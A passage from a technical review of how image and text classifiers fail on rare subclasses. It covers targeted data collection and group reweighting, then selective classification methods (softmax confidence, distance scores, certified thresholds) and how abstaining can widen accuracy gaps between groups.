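The method measures whether the labels within a group are out of proportion, not whether the group is rare, so a very small group with the same mix of labels as the rest of the data would get no new examples. The rewritten texts may also have the wrong label. One of the method's filters favours rewritten texts on which the model makes the same prediction as on the original. But the originals have a high loss, so that prediction is often wrong, and agreement with it doesn't show that the label still fits.

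These experiments tested GEORGE on three of the collections. GEORGE had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO trained with the recorded groups on business reviews (78.8% against 76.7%) and hate speech (56.4% against 54.9%), but lower on the third collection. So the recorded groups are not necessarily the most useful ones for training.

### How much data to collect, and for which subclass

A developer with a budget for new examples has to decide how to divide it. *Representation Matters* models the error on group *g* as

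error(*g*) ≈ σ²/*n_g*^*p* + τ²/*n*^*q* + δ,

where *n_g* is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total number. The first term falls as the group itself grows, and the second falls as the whole training set grows, because examples from other groups help too. The remaining error, δ, stays however much data the developer collects. The formula applies only above some minimum group size.

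Suppose σ² is 2, τ² is 5, both exponents are 0.5 and δ is 0.02. With 100 examples of a rare subclass in a training set of 10,000, the error is 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.02, or 27%. Adding 300 examples of the subclass lowers the error to about 17%, while adding 300 examples of other subclasses lowers it by less than 0.1 points. The benefit shrinks quickly. The first 300 added examples of the rare subclass halve the first term from 0.20 to 0.10, but halving it again would take another 1,200.

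The formula also implies that random sampling doesn't maximise overall accuracy. If two groups have the same constants, the total error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(1 + *p*). With *p* at 0.5, a subclass that makes up 10% of the population should make up about 19% of the training data. Collecting equal numbers from each group instead minimises the error on whichever group does worse. Real groups have different constants, so *Representation Matters* suggests estimating them from a small initial sample before collecting the rest of the data.

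Some subclasses don't need extra examples. Alloula and colleagues tested three common reasons for giving a subgroup more data: that it was scarce in the original training data, that the model did badly on it, and that its classes were unbalanced. None of them reliably predicted whether more data would help. Chest X-rays with support devices made up less than 20% of the original training data, but the loss on them didn't fall as their share of the later training data increased. The distance between subgroups in the network's features predicted the benefit of more data better.

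Pan and colleagues asked whether equal shares of the training data are the only good target. They modelled each of four subgroups as a Gaussian cluster and calculated the accuracy, averaged equally over the subgroups, for 117,649 ways of dividing the data. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the other divisions gave at least 91.8%. They then used calculus to find the change in shares that would raise this average fastest. Depending on the starting shares, that change could differ greatly from a move towards equal shares.

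In the waterbird test where oversampling to equal shares failed, oversampling to the calculated shares raised worst-subclass accuracy to 54.1%. The method also improved accuracy faster than balancing did in data-collection experiments on images and text, though the starting points were chosen because theory predicted a difference there. The calculation requires subgroup labels and an estimate of how easily the network can distinguish the attributes. In the wider set of 343 divisions tested on real networks, no subgroup's starting share was below about 1.6%, so the results provide little evidence about rarer subclasses.

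### What the remedies can cost

Improving the worst subclass often lowers average accuracy. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that group DRO raised worst-subclass accuracy on CelebA from 47.7% to 89.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.6%. Blond men, initially the worst subclass, make up about 1% of the data. Among 10,000 pictures, errors on the 100 blond men would fall from about 52 to 11 or fewer, but errors on everyone else would rise by about 270. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It might well be if the rare subclass were untreated collapsed lungs and the extra errors were false alarms that a doctor could quickly dismiss.

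Training to make up for a rare subclass doesn't always lower average accuracy. With subclass labels for the validation set, To and colleagues' ensemble raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.1% to 96.0%, but lowered it by about 2 points on CelebA.

Overfitting limits what a network can learn from a few rare examples. Wang and colleagues kept a network's features fixed and fitted its output layer to either balanced training data or balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, worst-subclass accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. A likely reason for the gap is that the network had memorised the training images. It may be better to set aside some rare examples for fitting the output layer than to use all of them to train the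 features.

Wrong labels do more damage when a training method concentrates on a small group. The original Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels, group DRO's worst-subclass accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Some of this rise may come from more accurate test labels rather than better training.

The problem is more serious when the rare examples in the training data don't represent the ones the classifier will encounter. To test this, Jo and colleagues removed all blond men with glasses from the CelebA training data, then tested the networks on data in which every blond man wore glasses. They chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, and all the methods in the table used group labels for training.

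| Method | Worst-subclass accuracy, original data | Worst-subclass accuracy, glasses only in the test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA, which mixes pairs of examples | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR, fitted to training data | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE, which starts with balanced data and adds the rest in stages | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE, the best method on the original data, lost almost 35 points. Some of the drop may be because blond men with glasses are harder to classify, even for a network trained on them. The shift did less harm on Waterbirds, where the researchers trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds. Group DRO scored 91.7% on the seabirds, compared with 94.1% on the original data with corrected labels.

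Jo and colleagues' own method extends group DRO. During training, it moves each example's features a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss and trains the network to classify the result correctly. The distance is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the size of the group, so it is about five times as large for a group of 56 examples as for a group of 1,387. The network therefore trains on a wider range of variation around each example from a smaller group, but it still lost 18 points in the glasses test. Developers who collect more examples of a rare subclass should therefore look for variety within it, since 1,000 pictures of white cats from one photographer may not help the network recognize white cats in other pictures.

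### Does web-scale pretraining solve the problem?

Many developers now start from a model pretrained on a very large collection of images or text. Such a collection contains far more white cats than any single project could gather, so the model may already have been trained on examples of a subclass that is rare in the developer's own data. GEORGE got better results with pretrained features, which suggests that pretrained models can distinguish many subclasses that a network trained only on the task does not.

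But large collections have rare combinations too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the accuracy of CLIP, the image-text model that Domino uses, with how often pairs of concepts occur together in LAION-400M, a web collection of captioned images. The measure was pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log[P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

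If cats and sofas each appear in 1% of captions, we would expect them to appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. A pair that appears together less often than chance predicts has a negative PMI, even if both concepts are common.

The researchers generated images of many such pairs and tested whether CLIP could identify the object in each without further training. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with PMI and differed by 18% between pairs that often occur together and pairs that rarely do. The image generator may also have drawn unusual pairs less well, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, a rare subclass is often this kind of pair, a common object with an uncommon attribute or setting. Zhou and colleagues found that networks can sometimes combine parts they have learned separately, but CLIP evidently doesn't do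 so reliably.

PMI removes the effect of how common each concept is, so this result doesn't show how accuracy depends on a single concept's frequency. The result also concerns relative rather than absolute frequency. If two concepts each appear in 0.1% of 400 million captions, about 40 captions still mention both at a PMI of −2.3.

The choice of pretrained model also affects how well later remedies work. When Rao and colleagues replaced one pretrained language model with another, the prototype ensemble's worst-group accuracy fell from 69.6% to 59.7% on disaster messages and from 56.7% to 34.3% on hate speech, while group DRO's fell by about 2 points on each. They suggest that the ensemble lost more accuracy because it keeps the model's features fixed, and a new output layer can't recover a distinction that those features don't contain.

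## Can a running classifier flag its own likely errors?

Retraining helps only with subclasses that someone has found, and even there it leaves some errors. Developers can limit the harm from the remaining errors by letting the running classifier abstain when a prediction is doubtful and refer the case elsewhere, as in the York run-time test. This is called selective classification. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener set out its theory in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017.

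### Coverage and risk

A selective classifier needs a reliability score for each prediction and a threshold. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, also lowers the risk. The risk–coverage curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The area under it (AURC) sums up how well the score ranks the predictions, and lower is better. For *N* predictions sorted from most to least confident, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives it as

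AURC = (1/*N*) × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R_N*),

where *R_k* is the error rate among the *k* most confident predictions. Suppose five predictions, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AURC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error rate, this ranking | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.197 |
| Error rate, perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 0.13 |

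Even a perfect ranking can't bring the area to zero, because two of the five predictions are wrong. A random ranking gives, on average, an area equal to the overall error rate, which is 0.4 here. A more accurate network therefore gets a lower AURC even if its score ranks errors no better. To compare networks fairly, researchers often subtract the area for a perfect ranking, which leaves an excess AURC of 0.067 in the example.

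Errors near the top of the ranking add much more to the area than errors near the bottom. In a list of five, an error in first place adds 0.457 and an error in last place adds 0.04. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also reports a measure that gives less weight to errors near the top, because it divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images instead of the number accepted. With this measure, an error in first place adds 0.2 and an error in last place still adds 0.04.

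The AUC can also measure misclassification detection. Here it is the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. In the example, the correct prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. None of these measures determines which threshold to use.

### Softmax confidence and confident errors

The usual score for flagging likely errors is softmax confidence, the highest probability the network assigns to any class. It needs no extra computation and is hard to improve on. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured its average AUC as 0.920 across 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Softmax confidence works because a picture with some features of two classes tends to get similar scores for both, which lowers the highest probability.

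A classifier can still assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Softmax confidence depends on the differences between the class scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, while scores of 20 and 10 give 0.99995. After a network learns to classify a training picture correctly, further training can reduce the loss by making the scores larger. The network then also produces large scores for new pictures, including some that it gets wrong. A network trained on CIFAR-10 in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 held-out images but classified only 92.4% of them correctly.

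Inflated confidence does little harm to the ranking if it affects all predictions alike. A common correction divides every score by the same constant to make the confidence levels more realistic. In Kalita and Singh's tests on pretrained networks, the average AUC was 0.876 with or without this correction. Errors harm the ranking when they have more confidence than many correct predictions. A white cat that strongly activates the features of dogs would be such an error, and rescaling would not lower its rank.

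Because of this record, softmax confidence is the first baseline to compare a new method with, but the comparison is useful only if the baseline works properly. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) treated the activations in successive layers as a signal, extracted features such as their frequencies and trained a second network to predict errors from them. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.790 over three training runs, against 0.505 for softmax confidence and 0.502 to 0.557 for five other methods, most of them based on the network's outputs. That softmax figure is far below the 0.920 that Kalita and Singh reported and the 0.923 that Gogulapati reported on the same kind of image, so much of the apparent improvement may be due to a faulty baseline.

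Arunan's classifier was 94% accurate. A baseline AUC of 0.505 would mean that it was about as confident in its errors as in its correct predictions. That is very unusual for such an accurate network, so a fault in the baseline or in the choice of test images seems more likely. The new method's three runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one did no better than chance, and the average is well below what softmax confidence usually achieves. The detector's training errors and test errors also both came from the validation set. If they overlapped, even the scores of the two good runs are inflated.

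The frequency measure that motivated the work was only 1.9% higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If its values followed normal distributions, a difference this small relative to their spread would give an AUC of about 0.55. In the one run that tested it, removing the frequency features from the detector raised its AUC from 0.909 to 0.958.

### When can a second signal help?

Unfamiliar pictures are often harder to classify, but combining a measure of unfamiliarity with confidence doesn't always flag errors better than confidence alone. Suppose a network is wrong more often on unfamiliar pictures only because it is less confident about them. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.9, familiar and unfamiliar pictures would then be wrong equally often, so knowing which is which wouldn't improve the ranking. Kalita and Singh prove more generally that a second signal can help only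 if it tends to differ between right and wrong predictions for which the network gave the same class scores.

Another popular signal is stability, or whether a prediction stays the same when the picture is altered. One study tested it with six mild alterations, such as rotating the picture by two degrees or blurring it slightly. A prediction can change only if the overall change in the class scores is at least the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. With a gap of 10, for example, the overall change must be at least about 7.1. Stability therefore depends heavily on the gap, which the network's output already contains. Among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the overall change had an AUC of only 0.515 for identifying errors.

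On unaltered pictures, the stability score was worse than softmax confidence at ranking errors in every family of networks, by 0.016 on the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, and it required running the network seven times per picture instead of once. It added information when the pictures contained noise, but not when they had other kinds of corruption. A stable prediction can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, four pretrained networks kept their predictions under 91% to 93% of the alterations but were only 62% to 65% accurate.

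Averaging worked better than checking for agreement. When Kalita and Singh averaged the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies of each picture, the AUC on the CIFAR-10 networks rose from 0.920 to 0.939.

### Distance to the class centre

Activation-pattern monitors and surprise adequacy both use the network's features to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Gogulapati tested a simpler measure, the distance between an image's features and the centre of its predicted class. The test used a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 512 features in its penultimate layer, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. It misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images.

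To find the centres, Gogulapati ran 1,000 separate images through the network and kept the 931 that it classified correctly. He rescaled each feature by its mean and standard deviation, then averaged the features of each class. The distance for a new picture is

distance = √[(1/512) × Σ (*uᵢ* − *cᵢ*)²],

where *uᵢ* is the picture's *i*-th rescaled feature and *cᵢ* is the average of that feature in the predicted class. He then used another 1,000 images to fit a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of an error from a weighted sum of signals. One version used softmax confidence and entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. The other also used the distance.

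| Score | AUC | AURC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 0.009 | 8 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 0.009 | 8 | 281 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 0.018 | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 0.009 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 0.014 | 34 | 286 |

Rejecting the 1,000 predictions with the lowest softmax confidence removed 425 of the 708 errors, or 60%. Misclassified pictures were farther from their class centre on average, but adding this distance to confidence and entropy made the ranking of predictions worse.

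This is surprising, because the formula could have given the distance a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting method is the cause. Logistic regression is designed to estimate error probabilities accurately, which isn't the same as ranking predictions correctly by their risk of error. Most predictions have a confidence close to 1, where small differences still help identify the wrong ones. In the fitted formula, being one standard deviation farther from the class centre raises the estimated odds of an error by 80%. A fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 raises them by only about 46%, assuming that one other class gets the remaining probability. The distance can therefore reorder the most confident predictions, where the combined score lost the most.

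He didn't test this explanation, and all the results come from one training run. The AUC drop of 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049) is too large to come from the choice of test images, but another network might behave differently.

### Distance in the leftover directions

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a distance that adds information missing from softmax confidence. One of their networks, ViT-B/16, describes a picture with 768 features, and confidence reduces these to a single number. Near any given picture, confidence changes fastest along one direction in this 768-dimensional space. Small movements in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave confidence almost unchanged. Two pictures can therefore have the same confidence even though one has ordinary features for its class and the other has features that no training picture had.

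Most distances still add little to confidence, according to Shin and Kim, because they mainly measure how well a picture fits one class rather than another, which confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation before measuring the distance. It has four steps:

1. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the features of correctly classified training pictures vary most. CANARY discards the first 512 of these, which leaves 256 for ViT-B/16.
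2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new picture to its 100th-nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class.
3. It converts both signals into ranks between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation pictures. For confidence, *s*ₘ is the share of these pictures with confidence no higher than the new one's. For distance, *s*ᵣ is the share that are farther from their neighbours than the new picture is.
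4. It combines the ranks as *w* ln *s*ₘ + (1 − *w*) ln *s*ᵣ, with the weight *w* that ranks errors best on ordinary validation pictures.

Suppose the classifier is fairly confident about picture A (confidence rank 0.6), but A is very far from its neighbours (distance rank 0.01). Picture B has a confidence rank of 0.3 and a distance rank of 0.5. With *w* = 0.8, A scores −1.33 and B scores −1.10, so the system rates B as more reliable despite its lower confidence. With *w* = 0.95, A scores −0.72 and B scores −1.18, so it rates A as more reliable. The chosen weights ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, so confidence always had most of the weight.

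Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet networks on 77 altered or unusual versions of the test data, for 385 conditions in total. Most versions were corruptions such as blur and fog at five levels of severity. The others were photographs chosen for being hard to classify, and renditions of objects such as drawings and sculptures. CANARY was at least as good as softmax confidence in 382 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by AUC. Its largest loss in AUC was 0.0002.

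The gains were very consistent but mostly small. The average AUC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4, the network whose confidence ranked errors worst. The second gain means that, out of every thousand pairs of one correct prediction and one error, about nine more are ordered correctly. The largest gains came on the renditions, where the AUC of one network rose from 0.820 to 0.839. The 385 conditions provide much less evidence than 385 independent tests would, because they reuse the same five networks and apply many of the corruptions to the same pictures.

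Shin and Kim report that CANARY helps most when a classifier's confidence ranking is weakest. They compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in the final stage of training. The average gain was 0.08 percentage points for the version with the better confidence ranking and 0.42 points for the other. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation data to estimate whether CANARY is worth adding. The method needs about 0.6 gigabytes to store the training features for ViT-B/16, but takes only about 50 microseconds per picture.

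CANARY can't detect an error if the picture looks typical of the wrong class even in the leftover directions. The commonality score and the activation-pattern monitors have the same weakness.

### Why the two results can both be right

Both studies found that distance is a poor replacement for confidence. In Shin and Kim's tests, a standard nearest-neighbour distance that used all the features had an AUC of 0.494 on ViT-B/16, no better than guessing. The studies' results conflict only on whether distance helps when combined with confidence, and several differences between the experiments could explain this.

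Confidence already ranked errors well on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images Gogulapati tested. It did worse on the altered and unusual images Shin and Kim tested, which left more room for improvement. Shin and Kim's results on CIFAR-100, with two networks more like Gogulapati's, fall in between. The AUC on corrupted images rose by only 0.004 on one network and 0.001 on the other. Distance in the leftover directions, used alone, had an AUC of about 0.56 on these networks, compared with about 0.75 on ViT-B/16.

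The distances differ too. Gogulapati's centre-based distance uses all 512 features, so the classifier's confidence may already reflect much of what it measures. It also assumes that each class forms a single cluster around its centre. If most cats are dark, white cats could be far from the average cat even when they are close to other white cats. A nearest-neighbour distance can allow for this, although the 100th neighbour of a white cat will be another white cat only if the training data contain enough white cats.

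The rule for combining the signals may matter most. Shin and Kim chose a single weight on tens of thousands of validation images to rank errors as well as possible. If the distance had been useless, the best weight would have been close to 1 and the result close to softmax confidence. Gogulapati fitted three weights to 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and didn't optimize them for ranking. Combining his distance with confidence by Shin and Kim's rule would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of rule.

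### Errors and foreign inputs

Researchers designed many distance-based scores to detect out-of-distribution inputs rather than errors. The two tasks can require different decisions about a rare subclass. If a cat-and-dog classifier mistakes a white cat for a dog, misclassification detection should flag the prediction, but out-of-distribution detection should accept the picture because it shows a cat. If the classifier recognises the white cat, both should accept it. A handwritten digit belongs to neither class, so any prediction for it is wrong and both should flag it.

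A deployed system encounters both misclassifications and out-of-distribution pictures. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) evaluate the two problems together in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, using two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the picture belongs to the known population and the other, usually softmax confidence, indicates that the prediction is correct. Each accepted out-of-distribution picture counts as an error. Coverage is the share of the known population that the system accepts.

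Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so this version of AURC uses the lowest risk any pair achieves at each coverage level. The table compares softmax confidence alone with the best of the pairs tested. Similar unfamiliar pictures show new classes in the same style as the known classes, while very different pictures include digits and textures.

| Known images | Unfamiliar images | AURC, confidence alone | AURC, best pair of scores |
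|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.368 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet | Similar | 0.241 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet | Very different | 0.098 | 0.077 |

The second score reduced the area by 15% to 21% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different, but by only 3% to 6% when they were similar. Part of any gain is automatic, because a system with two thresholds can always set one to accept everything, so it can't do worse on this measure than a system with one. Calculating the measure also involves using the test labels to choose the best thresholds, and a developer wouldn't have those labels.

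Li and colleagues ran one test without this advantage. They chose thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pictures, then applied them to a mixture of CIFAR-100 pictures and MNIST digits. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are correct against the share of known pictures that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Using two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for confidence alone and 24.9% for the out-of-distribution score alone. The best thresholds for the test mixture would have given 31.9%. Choosing the thresholds on a different mixture therefore lowered F1 by about 6 points, much more than the roughly 1 point gained by using a second score.

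Training that makes a network better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs can make it worse at flagging its own errors. Li and colleagues compared standard training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits as out-of-distribution, but its confidence scores were less useful for telling its errors from its correct predictions on CIFAR-100. When one test combined both tasks, standard training did better.

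### Certifying a threshold

A developer might want to accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the error rate among them below 5%. A threshold that achieves this on some labelled images could have done so by luck, so Gogulapati computes an upper bound on the true error rate, with a method similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

The method needs labelled calibration images that played no part in training the network or fitting the scores. Suppose a threshold accepts *m* of these images, and *k* of the accepted predictions are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the true error rate at which there would be only a small probability, δ′, of seeing *k* errors or fewer. If there are no errors, the bound *U* satisfies (1 − *U*)^*m* = δ′, so

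*U* = 1 − δ′^(1/*m*).

With δ′ = 0.05 and one threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted images without an error are enough to certify an error rate below 5%. But the more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by chance. Gogulapati compared five scores, each with 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, for a total of 315 combinations. He therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which reduced δ′ to 0.05/315, or about 0.00016, and raised the minimum for certification to 171 accepted images without an error. For each score and calibration set, he chose the threshold that accepted the most calibration images while keeping the bound within the target.

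| Calibration images | Accepted by entropy | Errors among them | Upper bound | Test coverage | Test error rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 70.8% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 80.6% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 846 | 15 | 4.03% | 84.8% | 2.05% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the system accepted 8,482 of the 10,000 test images and made 174 errors on them, an error rate of 2.05%. This is far below the 5% target, mainly because the bound has to hold for all 315 combinations at once. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 15 errors in 846 images would give a bound of about 2.7% instead of 4.03%, so a developer who compares fewer options can accept more predictions.

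A score that ranks errors badly makes certification harder. With 250 calibration images, the system could not certify the 5% target using either the distance or the combination of all three signals, so it would have had to reject every prediction. With 1,000 images, coverage was 62.0% with the distance and 80.6% with the combination. A 10% target was too easy to be informative, because the network's error rate was 7.08% when the system accepted every prediction.

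With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration images, every bound holds for the population those images came from. This guarantee assumes that future images are independent draws from the same population, and that the developer fixed the network, the scores and the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. It covers the average error rate among accepted predictions, not the error rate on any particular kind of image. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gets a guarantee in another way, by estimating how much the chosen threshold depends on individual calibration examples.

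### At a new hospital

A classifier used at a new hospital receives images from a different population. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the undrained lungs. They set a threshold for each finding on validation images from the hospital that supplied the collection, then tested the networks on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each combination of X-ray and finding.

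The thresholds transferred badly, even where the networks still ranked the X-rays well. At the original hospital, one network detected 42.4% of edema cases (edema is a build-up of fluid in the lungs). At Stanford it detected only 0.8%, or one case in 121, although its AUC for edema there was still above 0.82. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold. These thresholds were for making a diagnosis, but a shift in the scores can also invalidate a threshold for accepting a prediction.

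Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the distance between a prediction's score and its threshold. This distance separated correct positive predictions from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.69, much lower than the figures for CIFAR-10, but it was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of network and hospital. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's positive predictions reduced the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%.

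They also tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. A doctor might distrust a diagnosis if the highlighted area lies outside the chest. They measured this by dividing the share of the highlighting inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. Adding this ratio to the confidence signals never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01, and for one network in Hanoi it lowered the AUC by 0.023.

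At the original hospital, predictions with more highlighting inside the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, after accounting for confidence, so the fitted formula treated them as less reliable, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the formula with labels from Hanoi, the weight on highlighting changed sign, but AUC rose by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.024). They advise hospitals to use local labels to reset the thresholds and recalibrate the confidence scores rather than refit the formula.

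## Do run-time flags protect rare subclasses?

When a classifier abstains on its least confident predictions, its overall error rate usually falls, but the error rate on a rare subclass may fall much less or rise. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard networks on five datasets and used softmax confidence to decide when to abstain. They defined each group by a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

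| Dataset | Task | Smallest group | Its training examples | Worst group's accuracy with more abstention |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
| CheXpert, modified | Fluid around the lung | Fluid, no support device | 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Toxic, mentions Christians | 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
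| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Implied, with a negation | 1,521 of 206,175 | Rose slowly |

Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, the more confident the network was about a picture of a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On MultiNLI, abstaining helped the worst group but helped others more. When the network answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

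The smallest group usually performed worst, except on MultiNLI. But Jones and colleagues chose these datasets because networks trained on them rely on misleading cues, so the results don't isolate the effect of rarity. The chest X-ray task, where support devices are the misleading cue, closely resembles the case of the undrained lungs.

### Why abstaining can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the confidence of a prediction, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. They rescale softmax confidence so that it is zero when a two-class network gives both classes a probability of 0.5. With a threshold τ, the classifier abstains on every margin between −τ and τ, and its accuracy on the rest is

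accuracy(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

A stricter threshold removes predictions from the middle of the distribution, so the result depends on how quickly each side shrinks. Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold rises from 0 to 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Share accepted at τ = 1 | Accuracy of accepted predictions |
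|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

In the last group, abstaining removes 78% of the correct predictions but only 55% of the wrong ones. The first two groups both improve, but the gap between them widens from 24 to 27 points.

For a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, Jones and colleagues prove that a stricter threshold never lowers a group's accuracy if it is at least 50% without abstaining, and never raises it if it is below 50%. When the distribution is asymmetric, a stricter threshold can still lower the accuracy of a group that starts above 50%. The worst groups on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays started above 50%, but their margins had a long tail of confident errors, and their accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold became stricter.

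*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) is a more recent test that applied pretrained image-text models to Waterbirds without further training. The models chose between captions naming 200 bird species or, in a harder version of the task, between captions naming just "waterbird" and "landbird". The table gives error rates for two of the models, at thresholds meant to accept 90%, 80% and 70% of the images. The paper's score ranks these predictions exactly as softmax confidence does.

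| Model and captions | Error rate overall | Error rate in the worst group |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 12.6%, 9.8%, 6.9% | 30.6%, 28.1%, 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 10.0%, 7.3%, 5.0% | 30.0%, 25.7%, 21.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP, two captions | 27.9%, 26.0%, 24.6% | 57.2%, 58.9%, 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two captions | 37.2%, 36.2%, 34.7% | 73.0%, 76.7%, 78.6% |

Abstaining reduced the overall error rate every time, but it raised the worst group's error rate when that rate was already above 50%. These models were not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so the cause here is the mismatch between bird and background, not the scarcity of such pictures in that set.

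### Making the groups more equal first

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers had substantially lower accuracy on the worst group than the hypothetical ones. A classifier can do at least as well as its hypothetical counterpart only if enough of its predictions on the worst group have almost no confidence. For example, if the error rate is 30% in the worst group and 5% elsewhere, predictions with a margin near zero must be at least six times as common in the worst group as elsewhere.

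This suggests reducing the accuracy gap before adding a threshold. When Jones and colleagues trained the networks with group DRO, accuracy was much more even across groups, and abstaining consistently improved accuracy in the worst group. Accuracy in that group rose about as fast as under the hypothetical classifier, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the chest X-rays. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy fell when the network answered only about 20% of all cases. But it was then answering less than 1% of the cases in those groups, and of the 20 most confident examples that the researchers inspected, 17 had wrong labels.

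This remedy is available only for subclasses that someone has already found and labelled.

### What an overall guarantee leaves out

Suppose a system accepts 10,000 predictions and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. If 300 of the accepted predictions come from a rare subclass and 90 of those are wrong, the subclass has an error rate of 30%. The other 9,700 predictions include 110 errors, or about 1.1%. A certificate that the overall error rate is below 5% would be correct, but it would not help anyone judge the error rate on the subclass.

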